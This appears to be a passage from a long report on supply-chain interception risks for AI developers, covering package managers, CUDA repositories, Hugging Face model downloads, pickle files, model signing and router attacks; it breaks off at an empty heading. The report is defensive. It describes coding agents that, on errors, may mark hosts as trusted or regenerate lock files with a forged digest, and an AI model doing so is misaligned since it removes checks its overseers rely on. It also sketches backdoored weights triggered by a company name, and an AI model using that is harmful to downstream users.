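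Suppose a build server at an AI company installs a package from an Ubuntu mirror over HTTP. Ubuntu's documentation describes the check that apt makes:

1. apt downloads an index called InRelease, which Ubuntu has signed with its archive key. The server received the matching public key when somebody installed Ubuntu on it.
2. The index contains the digests of several package lists. apt downloads the list it needs and compares its digest with the one in the index.
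3. The list contains the file name and digest of each package. apt downloads the package and compares its digest with the one in the list.

An interceptor who controls every reply can try to break in at any of these steps:

| What the attacker replaces | What happens |
|---|---|
| The package | Its digest does not match the list |
| The package and the list | The list's digest does not match the index |
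| The package, the list and the index | The signature on the index does not match Ubuntu's public key |
| Nothing, but the attacker sends an old, genuine index | The signature is valid, so apt may install outdated packages |

The last row is a freeze attack. apt refuses an expired index, but only if the people who run the archive have given it an expiry date. A newly built container may be more exposed than an ordinary server because it has no earlier index to compare with.

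The manual for APT lists the attacks this design is meant to stop, including control of a router and false DNS answers, the methods used in the EdgeStepper and 2023 attacks. The design also stops an attacker who has broken into a mirror, but not one who has broken into the server that signs the index or stolen its key.

apt makes these checks only for packages it fetches from a repository. If a developer downloads a package file from a website and gives apt the file's name, apt installs it without verifying it. Marking a repository as trusted in apt's settings also turns the checks off. Administrators can search the configuration files for that option and for the settings that allow unauthenticated or insecure repositories.

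### The 2019 flaw in apt

In January 2019 the security researcher Max Justicz showed that someone intercepting apt's traffic could make it install a forged package, even though the package index was signed. *Remote Code Execution in apt/apt-get* traces the problem to how apt divided its work.

apt leaves the downloading to a helper process. The helper saves the file, computes its digest and reports the result to the main process, which compares the reported digest with the one in the signed list. But the helper also copied part of the server's reply into its report without cleaning it first. An attacker could therefore insert a false message saying that the download was complete and had the right digest. The main process believed it, because it did not compute the digest itself.

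The flaw was in apt, which compared a signed digest with a value the attacker had supplied. The signature and the hash function both worked as intended. Justicz demonstrated the attack on a fresh Debian container and gained full control during an ordinary installation.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-3462* (2019) rates the flaw at 8.1 out of 10 and lists fixes for four Ubuntu releases. People had to install the fix with the flawed program, so Justicz advised them to switch off redirects, which the attack relied on, while they updated.

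Justicz used the case to argue that Debian and Ubuntu should make HTTPS the default. The usual objections are that signatures already protect the packages, that HTTPS makes them harder to cache, and that it hides little, because an observer can often recognise a package by its size. He replied that another researcher, Jann Horn, had found a flaw with the same effect in 2016, and that HTTPS would have stopped a network attacker from exploiting either flaw. A malicious mirror could still have exploited both. His argument is convincing because signatures protect users only if the program checks them correctly, and HTTPS adds a second barrier when the program fails to.

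Users can switch apt to HTTPS by changing the addresses in its repository list, if the servers support it. A minimal Debian system first needs the package of trusted root certificates, which apt can safely fetch over HTTP because it checks the signature.

### What a normal pip install relies on

pip installs Python packages, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Most AI frameworks are available this way. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip by default "does not perform any checks to protect against remote tampering". That sounds worse than it is, because pip does check the server's certificate, as pip's *HTTPS Certificates* explains. But pip has no independent way to tell whether the file it receives is the one the publisher uploaded.

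An ordinary installation works like this:

1. pip asks PyPI over HTTPS for the list of files that belong to the package.
2. PyPI replies with the address and SHA-256 digest of each file.
3. pip downloads a suitable file from that address and compares its digest with the one in the list.
4. pip unpacks the file. If it is a source package, pip also runs the package's own code to build it.

The digest in step 2 comes from the server, so it has the same weakness as the digest in Tencent QQ's updater. pip's documentation therefore describes the check as protection against damaged downloads, not as a useful guard against tampering.

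Developers can protect themselves with pip's hash-checking mode, which dates from version 8.0 in 2016. They list the exact version and digest of each package in a requirements file, and pip refuses any download that does not match. The digests have to cover all dependencies, because an attacker could tamper with any package left out. Debian's *repeatable-installs.md*, a copy of pip's documentation, says this protects against a compromise of PyPI or of the certificate system.

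When a developer marks a host as trusted, pip accepts it "even though it does not have valid or any HTTPS". A router running EdgeStepper could then send pip's request to a hijacking server, and pip would accept the forged package list and the malware.

| How the developer runs pip | Attacker without a valid certificate | Attacker with a false certificate for PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Blocked | Malware runs |
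| Required digests | Blocked | Blocked |
| PyPI marked as trusted | Malware runs | Malware runs |
| PyPI marked as trusted, with required digests | Blocked | Blocked |

The attacker only needs to mark the server that provides the list. The forged list can contain a download address on the attacker's own domain, for which the attacker can obtain a genuine certificate.

Requiring digests protects developers only if the listed digests are correct. pip can display the digests of packages it has just fetched, which makes the list easy to create. But if the network was already sending pip malware, the developer would copy the malware's digest into the list. It is safer to create the list with certificate checks on and have a colleague on another network create a second one to compare.

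Source packages can also bypass this protection, because their build code can download other files that pip does not check. The pip documentation therefore recommends that users who require digests also allow only ready-built packages.

*Secure Installs*, a page in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning tool MLflow, recommends requiring digests specifically to protect against interception. It explains how to generate them for all dependencies with a separate program, pip-compile. Since version 26.2, released in 2026, pip has also had an option to check digests only where the requirements file provides them. This helps people who combine pinned packages with code from a local folder, but a package without a digest is no better protected than in a normal installation.

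### uv, conda and npm

uv, a newer and faster installer for Python packages, writes the versions and digests it has chosen into a lock file. Later installations from that file have to match. The first download still depends on HTTPS, but a team that shares the file gets much of the benefit of pip's required digests without extra work. conda, which many researchers use for Python and scientific software, fetches its lists of packages and digests over HTTPS. It has an optional signature check, but most users never turn it on.

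npm installs JavaScript packages, which AI developers need for web interfaces and for some coding tools. It too keeps digests in a lock file. Until this year, npm also ran small programs called install scripts, which many packages include, as soon as it had downloaded them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' scripts unless the project explicitly allowed them. Version 12 also stops fetching dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses by default, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

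Stéphane Robert took the release dates of these defaults from npm's own registry:

| Program | Date | New default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10 | 7 January 2025 | Dependencies' install scripts off |
| pnpm 11 | 28 April 2026 | No packages published in the last 24 hours |
| npm 12 | 8 July 2026 | Dependencies' install scripts off |

pnpm is another installer for the same packages. Of these changes, the rule on web addresses matters most for interception, because a dependency could otherwise bring in a file from a plain HTTP address without the developer noticing. Blocking install scripts only delays a forged package, whose code will run when the developer's own program uses it. The 24-hour wait does not help either, since an attacker who can forge the registry's reply can also forge the publication date.

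### How many packages have attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that links a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. It could protect a download from an interceptor even if HTTPS failed, but the installer would have to check it.

PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024. It had previously accepted PGP signatures, which publishers made with their own keys, but PyPI (2024) found that nobody could verify many of them. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), PyPI disabled these signatures before introducing attestations. It now verifies each attestation on upload and rejects those that fail. Many publishers do not have to do anything, because GitHub's standard publishing process creates attestations by default for projects that use PyPI's automated login (Sigstore).

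| What was counted | Share with an attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17 per cent | PyPI (2025) |
| Packages on PyPI, npm, crates.io and RubyGems | 2.0 to 6.6 per cent, depending on the registry | *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) |
| The 50 most downloaded npm packages, April 2026 | 12 per cent (6 packages) | *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026) |

The first two figures are compatible because active projects upload more often. For example, if one package in twenty has attestations and publishes four times as often as the others, it accounts for 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17 per cent, of uploads. The share of packages better indicates how much of a typical project attestations could cover, although popular packages may differ from the rest.

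Neither pip nor npm checks attestations during a normal installation. npm has a separate command that checks them, along with the signature that npm's registry puts on every package. So if an attacker gets past HTTPS, an attestation on PyPI or npm does not protect a developer who runs only the usual install command.

If the installers required attestations, they would refuse most packages. If they made attestations optional, an attacker could leave them out, as TheWizards left the signature field empty in the forged QQ manifest. An installer also needs a record of whose attestation to expect, because an attacker can publish their own project and get a valid attestation for it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three ways to set that expectation, taken from SLSA, a standard for software supply chains. The installer can save the origin it finds the first time, the producer can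 declare the expected origin, or it can be recorded in the source code. The first is probably the easiest to introduce, but it does not protect the first installation.

Registries could also sign their indexes, as Debian and Ubuntu do. PEP 458, a Python proposal from 2013, would adapt The Update Framework to do this for PyPI. pip could then reject a forged index even if it came from a server with a false certificate.

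Neither attestations nor signed indexes stop a package whose own publisher is malicious.

### NVIDIA's CUDA repositories

CUDA is the software that lets programs run calculations on NVIDIA's chips, and most AI developers need it. NVIDIA's guide for CUDA 13.3 recommends installing it through the system's package manager. On Ubuntu, the developer first uses HTTPS to download a small package containing NVIDIA's public key, then installs that package directly from the file. Ubuntu's package manager, apt, then uses the key to check everything from NVIDIA's repository.

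The first step depends on HTTPS alone, because nothing checks a package installed from a file. An attacker who replaced the key package could sign all later updates. Packages install with administrator rights, so the attacker could also take over the machine at once. A company can avoid repeating this risk on every machine by downloading the key package once, checking it against copies obtained through other networks, and distributing it internally.

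NVIDIA also offers a standalone installer and publishes a list of MD5 digests on its website. Comparing digests can detect corrupt downloads, as the guide says, but not deliberate tampering. NVIDIA could close this gap by signing the list.

For automated build systems, NVIDIA publishes separate archives and a manifest with their addresses, sizes and SHA-256 digests. A build script that downloads the manifest each time it runs relies on HTTPS to protect both the manifest and the archives. If the developers check the digests once and save them in their own code, an archive forged later will not match.

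NVIDIA replaced its signing keys in April 2022. *Updating the CUDA Linux GPG Repository Key* warned that containers built from older images might still have the old key, so installing more packages from NVIDIA's repositories could fail. The correct fix is to install the new key package over HTTPS. A hurried developer might instead set apt to trust the repository without a signature, or copy a command from an old tutorial.

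One such tutorial, *nvidia x cuda on linux*, tells readers to remove the outdated key, but a later step for Ubuntu 18.04 fetches the same key again over plain HTTP. An attacker intercepting the connection could substitute a different key. The command adds the key to a list that apt uses for every repository without a key of its own, so the attacker might be able to forge Ubuntu's packages as well as NVIDIA's. Ubuntu has deprecated this way of adding keys since version 22.04 and recommends tying each third-party key to one repository.

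### Containers, GitHub releases and install scripts

A container image contains a program and the libraries and system files it needs. Developers usually request an image by its name and a tag such as "latest". The registry replies over HTTPS with a manifest that lists a digest for each part of the image, and the container program checks each part against its digest. As with pip, the digests come from the same server as the files.

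The image that a tag points to can also change. When NVIDIA changed its keys, for example, it published new driver container images under the existing tags. Developers can instead request an image by the digest of its manifest. Every part of the image then has to match a value they already have, so a false certificate does not help an attacker. However, the image no longer receives fixes automatically, so somebody has to update the digest.

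Many AI tools can also be downloaded over HTTPS from GitHub's release pages. Projects often put a list of digests next to the files, but it protects no better than NVIDIA's list. Some projects also sign their files, but the developer downloading them has to check the signature by hand.

Some projects ask users to download a script and pass it directly to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The script then runs before the user has read it, and it usually downloads more files, though the script itself is no easier to intercept than any other HTTPS download. The safest approach is to save the script, read it, and see whether it verifies the files it downloads before running it.

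curl, the program most people use to download install scripts, assumes plain HTTP if the address does not begin with https. The website may redirect the request to HTTPS, but an interceptor can answer the first request before that happens. Careful projects give the full https address in their instructions and include a curl option that blocks any other protocol.

### Company mirrors, decrypting proxies and disabled checks

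Companies often run their own package mirror, which downloads packages over one connection and serves them to staff over another. If it serves pip users over plain HTTP, an infected computer on the office network could pose as the mirror, much as Spellbinder poses as a router. An attacker at the internet provider could not reach that connection, but could forge packages that the mirror downloads from the internet over HTTP. The mirror would then store the forged package and serve it to everyone who requested it, even after the interception had ended. Companies should use HTTPS on both connections and give the mirror a certificate that staff computers trust.

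A decrypting proxy decrypts a company's traffic, inspects it and re-encrypts it using the company's own certificate. The developer's computer receives only the proxy's certificate, so it depends on the proxy to check the real server's. If the proxy accepts a bad certificate, someone intercepting traffic outside the company network can forge a package, and every computer behind the proxy will accept it as a normal HTTPS download. An administrator can test for this by visiting a site with a deliberately invalid certificate from behind the proxy and checking whether the connection fails. Exempting package registries from decryption avoids the problem.

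These proxies also lead people to turn off certificate checks. pip used to rely only on its own list of certificate authorities, so it rejected certificates that the company had added to Windows. According to a feature request on GitHub, a common workaround is to mark hosts as trusted. Another request was for Metaflow, a machine-learning framework, to add the same option for private repositories. Code Maven's *Configure pip on Windows to avoid SSL issues* gives a command that marks three of PyPI's addresses as trusted, then shows where pip keeps its permanent settings. An option saved there applies to every later installation.

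Version 24.2, from 2024, removed most of the need for this by making pip accept the computer's own certificates as well. Debian's *https-certificates.md*, a copy of older pip documentation, already said that using these certificates would typically make company proxies work. However, pip now also accepts false root certificates on the computer, like those Secret Blizzard installed in Moscow. The change is still an improvement for most companies, since a false root certificate is much rarer than a certificate error at work. Administrators can now remove the trusted hosts from pip's settings and see whether anything breaks.

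Old base images can reintroduce several of these weaknesses at once. An image from before 2019 may contain the flawed version of apt, and one from before mid-2024 has a version of pip that does not use the system's certificates. Regularly rebuilding images from a current base fixes both problems.

No one seems to have published measurements of how many companies use HTTP mirrors, faulty proxies or disabled checks. The tutorials and feature requests show that people do these things, but not how often. A company can count its own cases fairly easily by searching its code and settings for options that disable checks and for addresses that begin with "http://".

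### Coding agents that install packages unattended

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands, often install packages without anyone watching each command. They use the same package managers as people, so they have the same default protections. An agent on a laptop is exposed to whoever controls the home router or internet provider, but an attacker on the user's own network can't reach an agent running in a cloud data centre.

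Agents add risk mainly through how they respond to errors. A person behind a hijacked router who gets a certificate warning from pip may stop and ask someone, but an agent trying to get a program running may mark the host as trusted, a fix that appears in many tutorials. If a digest does not match, the agent may regenerate the lock file, which would then contain the digest of the forged package. How often agents do either is unknown.

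Some vendors limit what their agents can download. In 2025, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex had no internet access during a task unless the user allowed it, although the setup script that ran beforehand could install packages. GitHub's coding agent had a firewall that allowed connections to common package registries by default. Vendors change these settings often, so they may have changed since.

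A list of permitted domains stops an agent from contacting an unknown server directly, but HTTPS is still needed to verify that the server answering for a permitted domain is the real one. If the agent has turned off certificate checks, a false DNS answer for PyPI could get past a filter based only on domain names.

The safest arrangement is to install the packages beforehand, with digests required, and run the agent without internet access. If the agent needs new packages, the team can let it reach only an internal mirror over HTTPS and block outgoing HTTP. The team should also keep the agent from changing the package managers' settings, and have a person review changes to lock files and to npm 12's list of permitted install scripts. That list is part of the project, so an agent that can edit the project may be able to extend it.

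## Model downloads and what loading a model can run

After installing the packages, an AI developer usually downloads a model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and often take up tens of gigabytes. There is no public report of a China-aligned group or any other attacker intercepting a model download, but this is only mildly reassuring because a victim might well not notice. The most widely used download client relies on HTTPS and normally doesn't compute the digests of the files it receives, and antivirus programs cannot tell whether a model's weights are the right ones.

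### From a model's name to a file on disk

The Hugging Face Hub is the largest public collection of models, and many AI programs use its official Python client to fetch them. Suppose a team wants Fernwood, an imaginary model with 8 billion weights. The client works like this:

1. The team's script gives the model's name. It can also give a revision, meaning a version of the model's repository. This may be a label that can move, such as "main", or a commit hash, a 40-character value that identifies one exact version. Without a revision, the client uses "main".
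2. The client asks the Hub for the list of files in that revision.
3. For each file, the Hub's reply gives the commit hash, the size, a digest and a download address. For large files the digest is SHA-256.
4. The client downloads the file from a storage server.
5. It moves the file into a local cache and uses the digest from step 3 as the file's name.

Hugging Face keeps large files in a storage system called Xet, which splits them into chunks and stores identical chunks only once. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes how the client first fetches a list of chunks and then downloads them through links that soon expire. Each link is signed, but the signature only proves to the storage server that the client may fetch those bytes, not that the bytes are genuine.

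### The digest that the client does not compute

In an ordinary download, the client checks only that the file has the size the Hub reported. It names the file after the SHA-256 digest without computing that digest itself.

A Xet download may be stricter, depending on the software. The protocol requires the client to check the length of the unpacked data, but its description includes no hash check. In *XET*, a draft specification of the system, Denis (2026) recommends but does not require hash checks, writing that implementations "SHOULD verify hashes when possible". Checking hashes would not help much against an attacker who can forge the Hub's replies, because the expected hash also comes from the Hub. The attacker could also leave the Xet details out of the reply, and the client would fall back to an ordinary download for any file up to 50 GB.

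| Check by Hugging Face's client | When | Where the expected value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Every ordinary download | The Hub's reply |
| Length of unpacked data | Every Xet download | The Xet server's reply |
| SHA-256 of an existing file | When a large file is already in the chosen folder without a download record | The Hub's reply |
| Digests of all files | When the user runs "hf cache verify" | The Hub, at the time of the check |

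Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes the last of these. The command compares local files with the Hub's checksums and warns about missing or extra files. It is most useful when run on a different network from the one used for the download, because an interceptor on the original network who forged the model could also forge the checksums.

A forged file can persist because of how the client names cached files. If an attacker reports Fernwood's genuine digest but sends a different file, the client saves the forged file under the genuine name. When the team later requests the model over a clean connection, the client doesn't download it again because a file with that name is already in the cache. The team could detect the mismatch by running "hf cache verify" from a trusted network, then delete the cached copy and download the model again. The client could prevent the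 problem by checking each file's hash before moving it into the cache.

Even this check does not cover extra files that AI libraries may fetch from elsewhere, such as GitHub. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* says each library can manage these files in its own way.

### Ollama and ModelScope

Ollama, a popular program for running models on a laptop, downloads models much as container software downloads images. It fetches a manifest over HTTPS that lists a SHA-256 digest for each part of the model, such as the weights, the settings and the licence, and rejects any part that does not match its digest. This check catches damage that Hugging Face's size check would miss, but the digests still come from the server.

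Ollama normally refuses to use an unencrypted registry, but its "insecure" option allows it. Users who have set this option for an internal server should give that server a certificate instead.

Two colleagues can check that they have the same model by comparing the digests of their manifests. Ollama's list of installed models shows only the first 12 characters of each digest. Comparing these is enough to catch a mistake, but an attacker could find a harmful manifest with the same 12 characters by trying about 2⁴⁸ variants, which would take hours on a good graphics card. Ollama's local programming interface gives the full digest.

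ModelScope is a Chinese model hub run by Alibaba. According to a comment in an older version of its download code, in *swift.hub.file_download 源代码*, the SHA-256 value is unavailable when the user downloads by commit. People who used that version and specified an exact commit therefore got no digest to check the download against. A team that uses ModelScope should find out what its own version does or compute the digests itself.

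### Mirrors of the Hub

Since 2023, the Hub has been largely unreachable from mainland China without a VPN, and it can be slow elsewhere. Many people therefore use unofficial mirrors. The HF_ENDPOINT setting makes Hugging Face's client send its requests to another address. Companies use it too; the software company JFrog, for example, tells its customers to set it to their own model repository.

The mirror then gives the client the list of files, the commit hash, the sizes, the digests and the download addresses. HTTPS confirms only that the client has reached the mirror. If the operator, or someone who has broken into the mirror, replaces a model, the client's normal checks will not detect it. One unofficial mirror's copy of Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* has the mirror's own domain in the example storage links, apparently because the mirror automatically rewrites every address it passes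 on.

The mirror's operator may also receive the user's access token, because the client normally sends a saved token with its requests, and these go to the mirror when HF_ENDPOINT is set to it. A token can give access to a company's private models and, depending on its permissions, allow changes to them. Anyone who uses an unofficial mirror should first log out of Hugging Face or turn off the automatic sending of tokens, and should replace any token that a mirror may already have received.

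If the mirror's address uses http rather than https, an attacker on the network path can do everything the mirror's operator can. This matters most in China, where LuoYu and PlushDaemon have attacked organisations and where the staff of foreign companies' offices are among the people most likely to need a mirror.

A mirror is reasonably safe for downloading large files if the checksums come from somewhere else. A colleague outside China can read them from the Hub's website and send them through a trusted channel. "hf cache verify" is not enough if HF_ENDPOINT still points to the mirror, because the command would then compare the files with checksums from the mirror.

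### Pickle files

A forged model can do the most damage if loading it runs code. Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, allows this by design. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can put a few of these instructions in front of genuine weights, so that the malware runs and the model then works as usual.

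The safetensors format avoids this. A safetensors file begins with a short description of the names, sizes and positions of the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions for the computer to run, so an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recently created, popular repositories on the Hub and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent. Older models account for more downloads. People who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, and according to *PickleBall* (2025), repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Most programs load safetensors when they can, so that figure doesn't show how many people load the pickle version.

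Hugging Face scans pickle files on the Hub. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result in *DITTO*, it had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that malware-detection rules matched something in about 7 per cent of Hugging Face repositories, but most matches were markers of file formats or virtual machines, not signs of an attack. None of this scanning protects against interception, because a file forged on the way to the user has never been on the Hub, and the website would still show the genuine file's "safe" label.

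PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, has by default limited pickle files to a list of approved functions since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions offered the same restricted mode as an option, but a flaw let malicious files run code anyway, so teams with older versions should update rather than rely on it. Some other programs, such as joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, have no such limit and run whatever the pickle file contains.

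### Repository code, templates and altered weights

Some models need Python code that is not in the standard libraries, so their repositories supply it. By default, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, either stops or asks the user for permission before running this code. The trust_remote_code option gives permission in advance, and many tutorials and scripts include it. When it is on, an attacker who can forge a repository can add code to a model that never had any, and safetensors does not prevent this. Teams should leave the option off where they can. If a model needs its own code, they should read it and keep a copy of the version they checked.

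| Part of the model | Can it run code? | What common loaders do by default |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Yes | PyTorch 2.6 and later restrict it; joblib does not |
| safetensors weights | No, unless the reader has a flaw | Load them |
| GGUF file, as used by Ollama | No, unless the reader has a flaw | Load it |
| Python code in the repository | Yes | Transformers refuses or asks |
| Chat template | Not if the loader confines it properly | Transformers runs it in a restricted environment |
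| Altered weights | No | Load them without noticing |

Some loaders fall back to pickle when they do not find a safetensors file. An attacker who forges the file list can trigger this fallback by omitting the safetensors file. The user can prevent this by setting the loader to accept only safetensors.

A chat template is a short text that arranges the user's words in the form the model expects. Templates can contain simple program logic, and in 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a library that loads GGUF files, fixed a flaw that let a malicious template run code. Even without running code, a template can do harm, for example by adding a hidden instruction to every conversation. Templates are only a few kilobytes long, so an attacker can forge one much more easily than a set of weights.

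Altered weights can also change what a model does. Someone could train a coding model to leave out a security check whenever the code mentions a certain company, and to behave normally otherwise. The altered weights would be the same size as the originals, so comparing file sizes wouldn't reveal the change. Testing the model probably wouldn't either, unless the testers happened to mention that company.

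Altering a model's weights would be a lot of work for an espionage group. It would have to prepare an altered copy of the exact model the target was going to download, and send it from a server, since a home router can't store many gigabytes. Malware in a pickle file or in the repository's code would give the group control of the computer straight away. Altered weights make more sense against a team that blocks pickle files and repository code, or one that will build its own product on the model and pass the changed behaviour on to customers.

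### Fetching Fernwood in three ways

Fernwood's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each and are split across four safetensors files. The repository also contains settings, a chat template and the files used to turn text into numbers. The team's download script could request the model by name, request a specific commit by its hash, or request that commit and also check every file against a SHA-256 digest stored in the team's own code.

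| What the script uses | Interceptor with HTTPS working | Interceptor after HTTPS has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Cannot change the files | Can send any files, including an old version |
| Name and commit hash | Cannot change the files | Can send any files, unless the computer already has that commit in its cache |
| Name, commit hash and recorded digests | Cannot change the files | Can send any files, but the script refuses to load them |

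Even with HTTPS working, the interceptor can see how much data the team downloads from the Hub, and might be able to guess from a 16 GB download which model the team has chosen.

Fixing the commit, as in the second row, doesn't stop an interceptor from sending different files. Git computes the commit hash from the contents of the repository, so in principle it identifies every file. But Hugging Face's client only sends the hash to the Hub with its request and doesn't recompute it from what it receives. Fixing the commit is still worthwhile, because it protects the team if someone later takes over the publisher's account and uploads a malicious version to "main".

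A team can use the commit hash to check a download by fetching the repository with Git, which computes the hashes of everything it receives. The commit covers small files directly and large files through their SHA-256 digests, which Git's extension for large files checks during download. Git's own hashes use SHA-1, which is old, but as with MD5, it is still hard to create different data that matches an existing hash.

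With Hugging Face's client, the team has to write the digest check itself, because the download function described in Hugging Face's *Downloading files* accepts a revision but no expected digest. Some other clients accept an expected digest, such as HfHub for the Elixir programming language, which takes a SHA-256 value for a file. Hashing 16 GB takes less than a minute on most recent computers.

The check has to come before the script loads anything and cover every file, not only the four large ones. The script should then load the model in offline mode, so that the loader can't fetch an unchecked file. Before the script relies on the recorded values, somebody should compare them with the Hub's through a different network, as with pip's required digests.

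### Who signs models

A publisher's signature would spare the team that first comparison. In June 2025 OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, launched a common specification for signing models, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and other companies. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher's program computes the digest of each file in the model's folder and lists the digests in a manifest.
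2. The publisher signs the manifest and puts the signature in a separate file next to the model.
3. The user's program computes the digests again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature and who made it.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four ways to sign a model: with a plain key, with a certificate the publisher made, with one from a certificate authority, or through Sigstore. Publishers who use Sigstore do not have to manage a long-lived key. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, they log in with an existing account and receive a certificate for it, and a public log records the signature.

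As with package attestations, the user has to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's identity and the service they log in with. If a user copies the identity from a forged model page, the forged model will pass verification. A publisher should therefore announce its signing identity in several places, and a team should record it once and keep it.

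According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and datasets. There seem to be no figures for the share of public models that are signed.

No common loader blocks unsigned models, and PyTorch, Transformers and Ollama all load them without a warning. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that even for NVIDIA's signed models, enforcement on the download path "remains manual". It also describes the closest thing to an exception, an add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs on groups of servers. The add-on checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model can start, but only if an administrator has labelled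 that program for checking. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings, which publishers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. The attack succeeded when only the weights were signed. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would have stopped it.

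To fit a model on a laptop, many people run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by a volunteer. The copy contains different bytes, so the publisher's signature on the original does not match it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the verifiability gap. The publisher can close the gap by also releasing and signing quantized versions. If it hasn't, a team can verify the original and make its own quantized copy.

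## Staff computers, home networks and travel

An AI developer that checks every package and model it downloads may still have staff whose laptops run a chat program with an unsafe updater. None of the reports on the China-aligned groups names an AI company as a victim, but this is weak reassurance because ESET could not identify many of the victims and describes others only by industry. Several known victims were in situations that an AI developer's employees could easily be in.

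| Situation | Closest reported victims | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chat, typing or office software | Users of QQ, Sogou Pinyin and WPS Office in China, Japan and Britain | Very close, since the software is the same |
| Branch office in Asia | The Chinese office of a Japanese engineering company; a Japanese manufacturer's branch in Cambodia | Close |
| Supplier in Asia | A Taiwanese electronics manufacturer in China | Close, but no report follows the attackers from there to a customer |
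| Home router | People whose routers a Russian group reconfigured | Same kind of device, but the attackers wanted logins |
| Hotel or conference network | Diplomats in Southeast Asia sent to a fake update page | Partial, since the report does not mention hotels |

Someone who writes to relatives in Chinese may have Sogou Pinyin on a work laptop, or QQ on a personal computer they also use for work email. The risk comes from the program and the network, whatever the user's nationality. Users far from China are also at risk, as Blackwood's victim on a British university network shows. Windows and macOS both include a Chinese typing program that is updated with the operating system, so most people don't need Sogou's.

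In a branch office, everyone's traffic crosses the same router and provider, and local staff are more likely to need Chinese software. If the office has a permanent connection to headquarters, an intruder could use it to reach headquarters too. ESET considers PlushDaemon able to compromise targets anywhere in the world, so an office outside Asia needs the same precautions.

### Forest Blizzard's router campaign

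The best measurements of attacks on home routers come from a Russian campaign. Forest Blizzard, a group within Russia's military intelligence service, changed the DNS settings of home and small-office routers so laptops and phones behind them sent DNS queries to the group's servers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the group exploited known flaws in mostly old or unpatched routers and installed no malware on them.

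According to Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026), the attackers usually passed on the correct DNS answer, so the victim reached the real website. In a limited number of cases, such as some requests for Outlook's web mail, they gave a false answer that sent the victim to their own server. That server had no valid certificate, so the browser showed a warning. If the user clicked past it, the attackers could read the mail and copy the login token, which lets a thief into the account without the second login code.

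Lumen counted the addresses that sent DNS queries to the group's servers between 12 December 2025 and 13 January 2026:

| Queries from one address | Number of addresses |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | More than 290,000 |
| At least 5 | About 40,000 |
| At least 10 | About 18,000 |

Lumen has moderate confidence that the last group were victims. Krebs on Security's figure of more than 18,000 networks covers those where the hackers could have tried to take users' tokens. The number of people who lost a token is unknown and probably much smaller. Microsoft found over 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the false DNS servers.

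Changing the DNS settings required no interaction from the user. Lumen describes the whole attack that way, but Microsoft and the FBI both say that the attackers could read encrypted traffic only if the user ignored the warning.

An updater that uses plain HTTP gives no warning, so the same router settings would work better against it than they did against web mail. Microsoft has seen the group use this access only to collect information, but notes that an attacker could also use it to deliver malware.

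The group had used the method sparingly since at least May 2025. Lumen saw it spread widely from 6 August, the day after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described another of the group's tools. American authorities and several companies have since taken the servers offline.

The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) advises owners to replace routers that no longer get updates and suggests that employers encourage staff to replace old devices they use for remote work. An AI developer could buy new routers for its staff at modest expense, and they would not have to judge whether an old one is safe.

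In March 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped certifying new consumer routers made abroad, though owners may keep those they have. This does little about the routers in Forest Blizzard's campaign, which were mostly old, and it could lead people to keep old routers longer.

### Hotel and conference networks

Travellers expect a new Wi-Fi network to open a login page, so a false one is easy to believe. *Deception in Depth* (Whitsell, 2025) describes how a Chinese group, UNC6384, targeted diplomats in Southeast Asia this way. The attackers answered Chrome's unencrypted check for a login page and redirected the browser to a blank page with a button for installing "missing plugins".

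The page used HTTPS with a valid certificate, because the attackers owned its domain. It also showed instructions for getting past Windows' security warnings. The downloaded program carried a valid code signature in the name of a Chinese company and installed a backdoor whichever button the user pressed.

Google thinks the interception happened on compromised devices in the targets' own networks. An intruder on a hotel's router could do the same, but there is no sign that this group did. Unlike the hijacking of an updater, this attack worked only if the user installed something, so staff can avoid it by refusing to install any program that a network offers them.

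Before a trip, staff should install all updates and turn off automatic updates in programs that do not check signatures. A company can also lend them a laptop with no saved passwords and no access to model weights.

### The AMD updater

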